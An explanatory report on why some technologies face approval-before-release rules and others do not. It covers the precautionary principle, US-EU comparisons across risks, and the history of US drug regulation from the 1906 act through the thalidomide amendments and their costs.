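# Why Some Technologies Attract Precautionary Regulation While Others Escape It

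## What precautionary regulation is

In the United States and the European Union, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the evidence and approved the drug. A company can launch a social network without permission, sign up a hundred million people, and deal with lawsuits, fines and new statutes as they come. Nuclear reactors, like drugs, need prior approval. Cryptocurrency, like social networks, began without that requirement in most countries. Genetically modified crops came to be regulated quite differently in the United States and Europe.

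Under precautionary regulation, a government places binding limits on a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm, usually by making the developer show that it is safe. Drug regulation is the standard example. After-the-fact regulation relies on lawsuits, fines and recalls, which start only once harm has occurred or someone has broken a rule. Most technologies are subject to a mixture of the two, so it makes more sense to ask how precautionary a rule is than whether it is precautionary.

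In *Whose Precaution After All?* (2003), the Duke law professor Jonathan Wiener calls one policy more precautionary than another when it acts earlier and more strictly against an uncertain future risk. A policy can be early but mild, such as a warning label required from the first day of sales, or strict but late, such as a ban after twenty years of sales.

The other part is the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. Either the developer must show that a technology is safe, or the government or a victim must show that it is harmful. For example, under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, until Congress amended it in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. The EPA did this for five chemicals in 35 years, according to Noah Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its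 Critics* (2011). By contrast, the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires a firm that makes or imports ten tonnes or more of a substance to submit basic toxicity data to be allowed to sell it. Before REACH, European regulators had required about seventy risk assessments in thirty years, with more than 30,000 chemicals in production.

Sachs attributes the shortage of data to incentives. A firm that doesn't have to prove safety has a reason not to study the risks, because a study that finds a hazard could later be used against it in court. If this is right, the burden of proof affects how much people know about a risk as well as who wins the argument over it.

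How strict a precautionary rule is also depends on what the developer has to show. Wiener points out that a duty to prove "no harm" would amount to a ban, because no activity, including medicine, could meet it. Actual statutes require less, such as evidence that the benefits exceed the risks or that the product meets a fixed safety standard.

### The precaution scale

Timing and strictness together give a scale of six steps.

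- 0, no specific rule. Anyone may sell a new design of umbrella, subject to the general law on defective goods.
- 1, disclosure. California's Proposition 65 makes businesses warn people about exposure to substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm, but lets them go on selling.
- 2, standards enforced after release. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests and recalls cars already on the road.
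- 3, notice before release. An American firm that puts a new ingredient into a dietary supplement must generally notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 75 days before selling it. If the agency stays silent, the sale can go ahead.
- 4, approval before release. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of airliner until an aviation authority has certified the design.
- 5, moratorium or ban. The EU does not allow the sale of beef from cattle raised on growth hormones.

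The burden of proof tends to shift toward the developer at higher steps. Up to step 2, the government or a victim usually has to show a breach or an injury. At step 3, the regulator can examine the product early but still has to act to stop it. At step 4, the developer must persuade the regulator before earning anything, so delay hurts the developer.

A rule can rank high on the scale without being precautionary, because the scale measures only how strictly the rule restricts a product. Whether the rule is precautionary also depends on what people knew about the harm when they made it. The EU's ban on asbestos belongs at step 5, but it came after decades of deaths had shown that asbestos was harmful.

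### Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

Many of these rules appeal to the precautionary principle, a doctrine with roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) reports versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. A rule can be precautionary without appealing to the principle. American law required safety review of new drugs long before anyone spoke of a precautionary principle, and the United States has never adopted it as a general basis for regulation. In 2002 John Graham, then the White House official in charge of reviewing federal rules, called it a mythical concept.

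Under weak versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries, including the United States, adopted in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used ..." for postponing cost-effective measures. This allows governments to act early but does not specify what they should do. Sunstein regards it as a truism, though a useful one against industries that demand certainty before accepting any rule.

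Strong versions hold that an activity should wait until its proponent has shown that it is safe. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the proponent. Sachs defends a slightly narrower version, in which the threat must be serious before the burden shifts. Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, includes intermediate positions. He distinguishes a bare rule that uncertainty does not preclude regulation from rules that require a margin of safety, the best available technology, or prohibition until the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.

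Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives regulators no direction, because it forbids every course open to them, including doing nothing. This differs from the more common criticism that it costs too much or stifles invention. The strong version calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation can create such risks too, so the principle also forbids regulating. Regulation can deprive people of a benefit, as when slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. It can also push people towards a harmful substitute. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a costly limit on arsenic in public water may lead households to use private wells with more arsenic in them. Sunstein argues that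 people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks.

Sachs replies that the paralysis does not occur in practice. American law bans the sale of every new drug until its maker proves it safe and effective, and has done so for decades without paralysis. The strong principle, as he defines it, also allows some risk. The default response to a serious but uncertain threat may be a warning or a restriction on use, and a statute can exempt developers who prove that the benefits outweigh the costs. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which Sunstein himself calls generally sensible, precautionary measures should likewise be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, and officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

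European regulation of genetically modified crops illustrates what proportionate precaution can look like. In *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, Todt and Luján (2014) describe a procedure that assesses each product separately through limited field trials, time-limited authorisation and monitoring after sale. They offer it as an answer to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that safety comes from use and that precaution prevents the trial and error through which engineers learn. The staged procedure preserves some of that learning, at a smaller scale and under supervision. Todt and Luján do not claim that it allows as much innovation as there would be without the rules, and they doubt that anyone could settle that question in general.

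The reply seems to answer the charge of paralysis, but it leaves legislatures to choose which harms to regulate. The drug approval rule works because Congress chose a target, the harm that an untested drug might do, and built the procedure around it. Sachs accepts that legislation has to settle how serious the threat must be, which measure to apply and how much evidence to require. So the principle cannot explain why a legislature targeted reactor accidents rather than coal smoke. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* has the same difficulty with low-carbon energy, where refusing a technology also carries a catastrophic risk. It recommends gradual introduction under strict monitoring where the potential harm justifies it. This is reasonable advice to a regulator, but it does not explain why governments worry about some technologies and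 not others.

### Two kinds of error

Any rule for deciding under uncertainty will sometimes lead a regulator into one of two errors. The regulator can block something safe, which statisticians call a false positive or Type I error, and people lose income, freedom and whatever good the product would have done. Or the regulator can release something harmful, a false negative or Type II error, and people suffer the damage. Requiring approval before release guards mainly against releasing something harmful, while regulating after the fact guards mainly against blocking something safe.

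Suppose a regulator must decide whether to block a product that has probability *p* of being seriously harmful. Releasing a harmful product would do damage *H*, and blocking a safe one would lose benefit *B*. Blocking has the lower expected loss when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the damage would be as large as the lost benefit, the regulator should block only when harm is more likely than not. If it would be nine times as large, any chance of harm above ten per cent is enough. As *H* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for roughly this situation, where the potential harm is ruin.

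This calculation is hard to apply to a new technology because *p* is often unknown. Sachs's point about incentives matters here, since whether anyone finds out *p* depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. The calculation also leaves out a third option, which is to delay the product while testing it.

Steffen Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that looked like potential false alarms and concluded that only four had led to unnecessary measures. The OECD cites their review but treats the result as anecdotal, and a count of cases doesn't measure how much harm each mistake did. Wrongly rejecting one major energy source could do more harm than a great many needless warning labels. A drug that nobody developed because approval cost too much would also be hard to find in any such review. A well-known 2001 collection by the European Environment Agency covers the opposite error, in which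 governments left hazards alone long after warnings were available. Its cases include asbestos, tobacco and mad cow disease. Since both the review and the collection cover chosen cases, neither gives an error rate for regulation as a whole.

### Where five technologies stand

The table below applies the scale to the rules now in force. It gives a range where different rules cover different parts of a technology.

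The American entry for cryptocurrency is the least settled. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 in favour of advancing the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, but the bill needed 60 votes, as International Business Times' *The CLARITY Act Stalled In The Senate* (2026) reported. It would have divided responsibility for digital assets between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments such as shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Within days, both agencies began taking new steps under their existing powers.

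| Technology | Place | Step | Rule now in force | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | US | 4 | The FDA must approve each new drug before sale | The maker must prove safety and effectiveness |
| Drugs | EU | 4 | The European Commission or a national authority must authorise each medicine before sale | The maker must prove quality, safety and efficacy |
| Nuclear reactors | US | 4 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license construction and operation | The applicant must show adequate protection of public health and safety |
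| Nuclear reactors | EU | 4; 5 in some countries | National regulators license each plant under common EU safety rules; Germany and Austria do not allow nuclear power plants | The applicant must show safety; under a ban, no evidence is enough |
| Genetically modified crops | US | 2 to 4 | The Agriculture Department reviews crops that might pose a plant pest risk, and the EPA registers crops that make their own pesticide; food-safety consultation with the FDA is voluntary | The developer must show low risk where review applies; elsewhere the government must show harm |
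| Genetically modified crops | EU | 4; 5 for growing in some countries | The EU authorises each crop carrying foreign genes separately; member states may still forbid farmers to grow it | The developer must show safety for health and the environment |
| Social media | US | 0 to 2 | No general federal safety law; narrow statutes cover matters such as children's data and intimate images posted without consent | The government or an injured user must prove a breach or harm |
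| Social media | EU | 2 | The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, with outside audits | The platform must document its risks; the European Commission must prove a breach |
| Cryptocurrency | US | 2; 4 for stablecoins | The SEC and CFTC apply existing securities and commodities law; a 2025 statute provides for licensing issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar | The agency must prove that its law covers a token and that the seller broke it; a stablecoin issuer must qualify for a licence |
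| Cryptocurrency | EU | 3 to 4 | Issuers of most tokens must file a disclosure document before a public offer; exchanges and stablecoin issuers need authorisation | The issuer must disclose; the exchange or stablecoin issuer must show that it meets the standards |
| Cryptocurrency | China | 5 | The authorities prohibit trading businesses, fundraising through token sales, and mining | No evidence of safety opens the market |

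## What comparisons across many risks have found

The EU has stricter rules than the United States on genetically modified crops, social media and cryptocurrency, but the United States has been stricter about other risks. In *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) list examples of both. When they wrote, Europe was stricter about toxic substances, climate change and guns, while the United States was stricter about new drugs, lead in petrol, fine particles in the air and cigarette smoking. The American examples do not fit the conventional wisdom, which attributes such differences to national character. Wiener and Rogers illustrate that view with a 1999 remark by Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proven a risk, while Europeans would refuse one if there was a chance of risk.

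### Why famous cases mislead

Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease, so studying only one of these risks would give a misleading picture of which side is more cautious. American regulators have approved growth hormones for cattle since the 1950s. The EU banned hormone-treated beef, but the World Trade Organization ruled that it lacked sufficient scientific evidence of a health risk to support the ban. On mad cow disease, *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of a 2011 book of the same name, reports that the United States banned British beef earlier than the EU did and kept the ban far longer. The FDA also turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had yet shown that human blood could transmit the disease.

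Researchers seldom pick their cases at random. A risk tends to become famous when governments quarrel over it or one of them does something unusual, while risks that governments regulate alike attract little attention. A study of famous cases is therefore likely to overstate how much governments differ. Careful work on each case does not remove this selection bias. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *The Trouble with Cases*, warn that conspicuous but unrepresentative examples also distort regulation itself.

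Two books on transatlantic regulation illustrate the problem. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the Berkeley political scientist David Vogel, found a broad shift of precaution from America to Europe. The 2011 book that Fabry and Garbasso summarise found no such shift. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), several of whom edited the 2011 book, defend it in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, pointing out that the two books agreed on every risk they both covered except mad cow disease. Both sides attribute their different overall findings mainly to the choice of cases.

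### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, sampled risks at random to avoid selecting them for being well known. They pooled some 400 existing lists of risks, most of them from academic studies of how people perceive risk, and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 risks. Their random sample of 100 included smoking, smog and sea level rise, but also risks that few scholars of regulation would have chosen, such as sake, snowboarding, carpets and termites in food crops.

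Two of the researchers separately compared the rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a year +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They looked at American federal law and any state that had acted earlier or more strictly, and at EU law and the most precautionary European country they could find. They gave each score a confidence weight from 0 to 3, and scaled the weighted scores to stay between −1 and +1. They settled disagreements over scores by discussion.

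Sea level rise, apparently the only risk in the sample's "global" category, shows how this works. The researchers judged Europe stricter in all 35 years, so the unweighted average is +1.00. The weighted average is only +0.52, which means their confidence averaged about 1.6 out of 3.

The scoring also gives credit for acting first. Suppose the United States restricted a chemical in 1975 and Europe adopted an equally strict rule in 1985. The chemical would score −1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, for an average of −0.29.

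On a scale from −1 to +1, where positive scores mean stricter European rules and negative scores mean stricter American ones, the weighted average across all 100 risks and all 35 years was +0.04 and the unweighted average was −0.02. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. European rules became slightly stricter than American ones on average after about 1990, but the difference was still less than 0.1 by 2004. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, the same change that would result if only three of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

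An average near zero could conceal large differences that cancel out, so Hammitt and colleagues also sorted the risks by their pattern over time.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
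| Went back and forth, or followed another complex pattern | 12 |

For 12 of the 33 risks that stayed tied throughout, the researchers found no information on American or European regulation. Even without those 12, it was common for the two sides to remain equally strict. Of the 21 risks that shifted towards relatively stricter European rules, only five switched from being regulated more strictly in America to being regulated more strictly in Europe, and one other risk made the opposite switch.

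### What the scores leave out

Hammitt and colleagues compared laws as written and did not examine enforcement. They gave every risk equal weight, so sake counted as much as smoking, and they scored a slightly stricter rule the same as a much stricter one. They also did not record when evidence about each risk emerged. This omission is probably the most serious, because a late ban like Europe's on asbestos would still be scored as precaution.

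Some of the likely errors bias the results in a known direction. Scoring unclear cases as ties makes the two sides look more alike than they are. The team worked mainly in the United States and could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which may have exaggerated American strictness in the 1970s and therefore the later move towards Europe. One of the two scorers also gave weighted scores that were on average 0.10 more favourable to Europe than the other's, a larger gap than the entire 0.06 shift over the period. Both found the same slight rise after 1990, however, so the direction of the trend is more certain than which side was ahead in a given year.

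Fabry and Garbasso list most of the sampled risks, and their list raises further doubts. Four entries concern genetic engineering and three concern amusement parks or their rides, so the sample covers fewer than 100 separate subjects. Highway safety scored +0.67, meaning that Europe was stricter, but Wiener and Rogers had named it three years earlier as a risk on which America was stricter. One wrong score out of 100 would barely move the average, but it does make the individual scores a poor guide to the history of any particular risk.

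### Vogel's transatlantic shift

Vogel (2003) argues in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* that many American rules were stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and that European rules have often been stricter since. His evidence for the earlier period is strong. The United States required environmental impact assessments in 1969, and the EU followed in 1985. Congress passed a law in 1970 requiring catalytic converters in new cars, nearly two decades before the EU did the same. In the 1970s, American regulators also moved to ban most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, while the EU at first refused to act and then agreed to a 30 per cent cut.

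Vogel's 2012 book dates the shift to around 1990 and attributes it to changes in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria governments use to evaluate policy. Wiener and colleagues dispute the last explanation. American presidents had ordered cost-benefit reviews of new rules at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted a similar procedure from 2001. If such reviews restrain precaution, their timing would suggest the opposite of the shift Vogel describes.

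Vogel replied that his critics had studied a different set of risks. Wiener and colleagues quote him as saying that his subject was important risks to health, safety and the environment that arise largely from the decisions of business firms. He measured importance by cost, political salience or the size of the harm. On this view, counting every risk equally could hide a real shift in the risks that matter most.

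Wiener and colleagues tested part of this reply on their own data. They judged that business caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. Those 80 included all five risks, about six per cent of the group, for which regulation had switched completely from being stricter in America to being stricter in Europe. They also pointed out that tobacco and fine particles, arguably the deadliest risks in either book, both showed greater American strictness after 1990.

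This only partly answers Vogel. Counting only complete switches leaves out moves from equal strictness to greater strictness in Europe, which would also support him. Wiener and colleagues did not report how many of the 80 risks moved in that way, and they did not weight the risks by importance. But Vogel's use of political salience is also a problem, because a transatlantic dispute can itself make a risk politically salient. Europe probably became stricter on a group of prominent consumer and environmental risks, including genetically modified crops, without becoming much stricter in general.

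### Looking for causes

Wiener and Rogers considered five families of explanation for why America is stricter on some risks and Europe on others.

- Tailoring on the merits. Each government fits its rules to the costs and benefits it faces.
- Political systems. Governments differ in how they make decisions and in who can influence them.
- Risk perceptions. The public in one place fears a risk more than the public in another.
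- Trade protectionism. A rule shields domestic producers from foreign competitors.
- Legal systems. Courts and liability law differ, and so does the need for regulation in advance.

They concluded that none of the five explanations fully accounts for the pattern. For example, the United States had the same political and legal systems when it allowed beef hormones as when it turned away blood donors, so neither system can explain both decisions by itself. Protectionism might help explain a European ban that kept out American beef, but it cannot easily explain why the FDA refused blood from Americans who had lived in Britain.

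Comparing risks within one country is a more direct way to test whether national character explains regulation, because the country stays the same. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin compared nine British regimes in *The Government of Risk* (2001). A regime is the full set of arrangements by which a state sets a standard, gathers information and changes behaviour. The nine covered dangerous dogs, convicted paedophiles after release, local road safety, radon gas at home and at work, benzene from vehicle exhausts and at work, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water.

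British regulation of these risks varied widely. The government limited pesticides in drinking water to tiny amounts but only recommended exposure limits for radon, a natural radioactive gas. Hood and colleagues accept an estimate that radon could cause 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year. The government based road safety law on extensive risk analysis, but based its law on dangerous dogs on little more than newspaper headlines. Hood and colleagues tested three possible causes of these differences, and a summary of their book in *Risk&Regulation* (2001), a London School of Economics magazine, describes what each one explained.

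The simplest explanation was market failure. If governments step in only where markets and private lawsuits fail, they should regulate most heavily where individuals would find it hard to learn about a risk or avoid it. This explained some of the variation in regulation, but in other cases governments did much more or much less than the theory predicts.

Public opinion best explained how strict the standards were, especially when ministers felt public pressure. The strict European limits on pesticides in drinking water matched what the public wanted. But for years before the water industry was privatised, the government did not enforce them in England and Wales because it wanted to avoid the cost. A study that compares written rules, as Hammitt and colleagues' does, would have counted these limits as strict from the day Europe adopted them.

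Pressure from organised interests often explained what happened to a rule after the public demanded it. Environmental groups and public opinion supported European air quality rules, but the transport lobby delayed their implementation by several years. Police and probation officers pressed successfully for a register of paedophiles in 1997. Three years later, with the help of human rights groups, they kept the register confidential despite an aggressive media campaign to make it public.

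The geographer John Adams, reviewing the book in *Demoting the ruler of shaky kingdom* (Times Higher Education, 2002), objected that it takes the danger of radon for granted. If the gas kills few people, there is no neglect to explain. Adams also complained that the framework has so many dimensions that it can fit almost any case. Both criticisms have some merit, because a claim that a government regulates a risk too little depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, and nine regimes are too few to separate the effects of three drivers precisely. The variation among regimes is harder to dispute. Even pressure for greater openness, which many people regarded as a general trend, was strong in only three of the six British policy areas that Hood and Rothstein examined in *Risk regulation under pressure* (2001).

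National character therefore explains little, since neither side of the Atlantic is consistently stricter and a single British government treated different risks in very different ways. The particular risk and the public and organised groups concerned with it seem to explain much more, though neither study measures how much. In the transatlantic scores, a tie can mean that both sides banned something or that both ignored it, so the scores don't show which risks are regulated more strictly. Differences between countries may also be larger elsewhere, since Wiener and Rogers note that the United States and the EU are probably both among the more precautionary places in the world.

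Researchers could also use the random sample to test causes. In 2013 Wiener and colleagues said they were studying a smaller representative set of 30 risks for this purpose, but they do not appear to have published the results. Most of the evidence about causes still comes from histories of single risks, which can show how a rule came about but not how often rules come about that way. In their case studies, Wiener and colleagues traced the differences mainly to specific crises, the public's response to them, and the people and institutions involved in each decision.

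## How drug disasters led to approval before sale

American drug law moved up the precaution scale in three stages. An act of 1906 regulated labels (roughly step 1), an act of 1938 made companies notify the government before they sold a new drug (step 3), and amendments in 1962 made them wait for government approval (step 4). Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws each within a year of a drug disaster, but in both cases a reform bill had already stalled in Congress before the disaster.

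### The 1906 act and Elixir Sulfanilamide

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned labels that misstated a medicine's ingredients or purity, and a 1912 amendment banned false claims about what a medicine could cure, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* explains. Neither law required companies to test medicines before selling them, and the penalties could be small. Government chemists found in 1916 that Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine, according to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that proposes drug-style approval for AI.

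A bill to replace the 1906 act reached Congress in 1933. Drug makers and advertisers opposed it, and Royal Copeland, a physician and senator from New York, spent years revising it so that it could pass. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disputes, but Congress still had not passed the bill.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, which was effective against streptococcal infections, in liquid form. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes how the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for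 the remaining elixir, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

Selling an untested poison was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Walter Campbell, the FDA commissioner, was already pressing for a new law, and he used this "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" to show why the country needed one. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

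Under the new act, a company had to file an application with evidence that its drug was safe. The FDA then had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 study of drug regulation, points out two large gaps in the act. The FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked, and companies could give unapproved drugs to patients as "investigational" treatments with almost no supervision.

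### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He was mainly concerned that patients paid too much for drugs and that advertising misled them about what the drugs could do. He introduced a bill, but too few senators supported it.

In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed it, thought the safety evidence was largely anecdotal. She had also seen reports of nerve damage, and she asked for data on use in pregnancy. The drug would have gone on sale after sixty days if she had not responded, but she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. In November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced that he suspected the drug of causing severe birth defects. More than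 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Kefauver gave the story to the press in July 1962 to revive his bill, which he later said was losing momentum. Reporters and officials then learned that the company had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to some 1,200 American doctors, who had given them to about 20,000 patients. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) attributes birth defects in 17 American infants to thalidomide. Kefauver added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed the bill unanimously in October.

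The amendments required a company to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, whereas previously the drug was approved if the FDA didn't object. The company also had to prove with well-controlled clinical studies that the drug was effective, tell the FDA about its plans before testing a drug on people, and get their consent.

Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Econlib calls it ironic that Congress answered a safety problem with an efficacy requirement. The requirement makes more sense as part of Kefauver's older campaign against drugs that did not do what their makers said. His campaign against high prices was much less successful. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the bill's provisions on price competition before passing it. Thalidomide seems to have helped only the parts of the bill that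 Kefauver could present as protecting patients from bad drugs.

It is also unclear whether the new rules would have stopped thalidomide. Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believed they would not have. Laboratory rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than human embryos, so more animal testing might have missed the danger. Helen Taussig, the American cardiologist who told Kefauver about the birth defects abroad, thought the old system would normally have approved the drug too. If both views are right, Americans avoided the disaster mainly because of Kelsey.

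### When a disaster changes the law

Scholars of regulation often say that new laws follow tragedies because a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with rules. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), describe this account as a commonplace and as an alternative to the theory that industries capture their regulators. The tragedy account doesn't explain where the rules come from.

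The political scientist John Kingdon offered a fuller account in 1984. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts how he built on a 1972 model of organisations in which solutions exist before the problems people attach them to. Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, officials and experts develop proposals, often for years. The politics stream covers the public mood, elections and politicians' willingness to act. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and an advocate can join the three streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that these windows are often brief. An advocate who starts drafting a bill only after a disaster will probably be too late.

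Both drug laws fit this description well. Copeland and Kefauver already had bills in Congress, and FDA officials knew which powers they wanted. The disasters drew public attention and made the flaws in the existing law easy to see.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a push that opens a policy window, and he included disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, who has studied oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents, argued in 2018 that this definition was too broad. He limits the term to sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time.

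Birkland's narrower definition helps explain why Congress had not acted earlier. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that other medicines had been killing people. Dinitrophenol, sold as a slimming drug, had caused deaths and blindness for several years, and cinchophen, a painkiller, had destroyed patients' livers. A reform bill was available for much of that time. But those injuries happened gradually and among scattered patients, whereas the Elixir deaths all occurred within about two months and were traced to one product.

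Countries with more victims do not always regulate sooner. Thalidomide was sold in Britain and injured hundreds of children there, far more than in the United States. Yet Britain tightened its safety rules only in 1964 and did not require proof of efficacy until 1971, according to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014). The Americans may have moved first partly because they already had a bill prepared, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

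Two successes are weak evidence for a general theory, because both were chosen for having ended in a law. A proper test would also include disasters that led to no law. Some reform bill is pending on most subjects most of the time, so it is easy to find one after a disaster and call it the prepared proposal. The theory is more useful for explaining what a new law contains than for predicting when one will pass.

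### Why approval has lasted

A drug disaster can explain why Congress adopted approval before sale, but the requirement has long outlasted the public anger over thalidomide. One reason is that regulators and politicians get more blame when a harmful drug is approved than when a useful one is delayed or rejected.

By the earlier calculation for the two kinds of error, a new drug is worth approving when its probability of being harmful, *q*, is below *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of a safe drug and *H* is the damage from a harmful one. Suppose the public blames the regulator *k* times more for people whom a drug visibly injures than for people who suffer because a good drug is unavailable. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will then approve a drug only when *q* is below *B*/(*B* + *kH*).

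Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is 100 and *H* is 400. Approval is then worthwhile for any drug with less than a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If *k* is 5, the regulator's threshold falls to about 4.8 per cent. A drug with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful has an expected benefit of 90 and an expected harm of 40, so patients would gain from it on average. The regulator counts the harm as 200 and refuses approval. In practice the regulator would more often ask for further trials, so much of the loss is delay and expense.

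Nobody has measured *k* directly, but Seidman found good evidence that it was greater than 1 in the 1970s. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA commissioner, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals for his staff to count, but that they could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman's explanation is that an injured patient can testify and blame a particular decision, while someone who died for lack of an unapproved drug usually can't be identified. He compares this to the way people spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on mine safety.

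FDA reviewers also faced pressure to approve drugs. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists said their superiors supported them when they recommended approval and harassed them when they raised doubts. A government investigation later found that the agency's leaders had sidelined reviewers they considered too hostile to the industry, sometimes unlawfully. So *k* depends partly on who runs the agency.

Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains the FDA's power more broadly, attributing much of it to the agency's reputation as a protector of patients. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, emphasises Carpenter's evidence that officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence over companies and doctors. Campbell's campaign in 1937 and the provisions the FDA drafted in 1962 are consistent with this. Kelsey's refusal also gave the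 agency a hero, whom President Kennedy decorated. An agency with such a reputation has a strong reason to avoid approving another drug like thalidomide, and critics who want to weaken its powers have to argue against a well-known success.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) in 1957–61, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of whether the benefits outweighed this loss.

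Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had led doctors to buy useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned the truth. He found little difference between demand shortly after launch and demand four years later, and concluded that there had been little waste for the efficacy rule to prevent. He estimated that the amendments brought benefits of about $100 million a year, but cost $300–400 million through the loss of new drugs and of information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescriptions, as Healthcare Economist notes. His estimates for safety were much more speculative, but he thought the rules went too far in avoiding risk there too.

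FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the supply of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline in his model, and he objected that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, attacked the use of sales to measure a drug's worth, since doctors often prescribed drugs badly. This is a serious objection to Peltzman's method, because demand for a useless drug would not have fallen if doctors never learned that it was useless. Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans were missing, which was less fair because many of the drugs in Peltzman's calculation had never been developed.

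A comparison with Britain helps show how much of the decline was due to regulation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), whose work Danzon and Keuffel review, measured the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research. It fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain, which had no efficacy rule at the time. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly halved it. New drugs' share of total sales also fell, from 20 per cent to 5.5 per cent, which suggests that the missing drugs were not all trivial.

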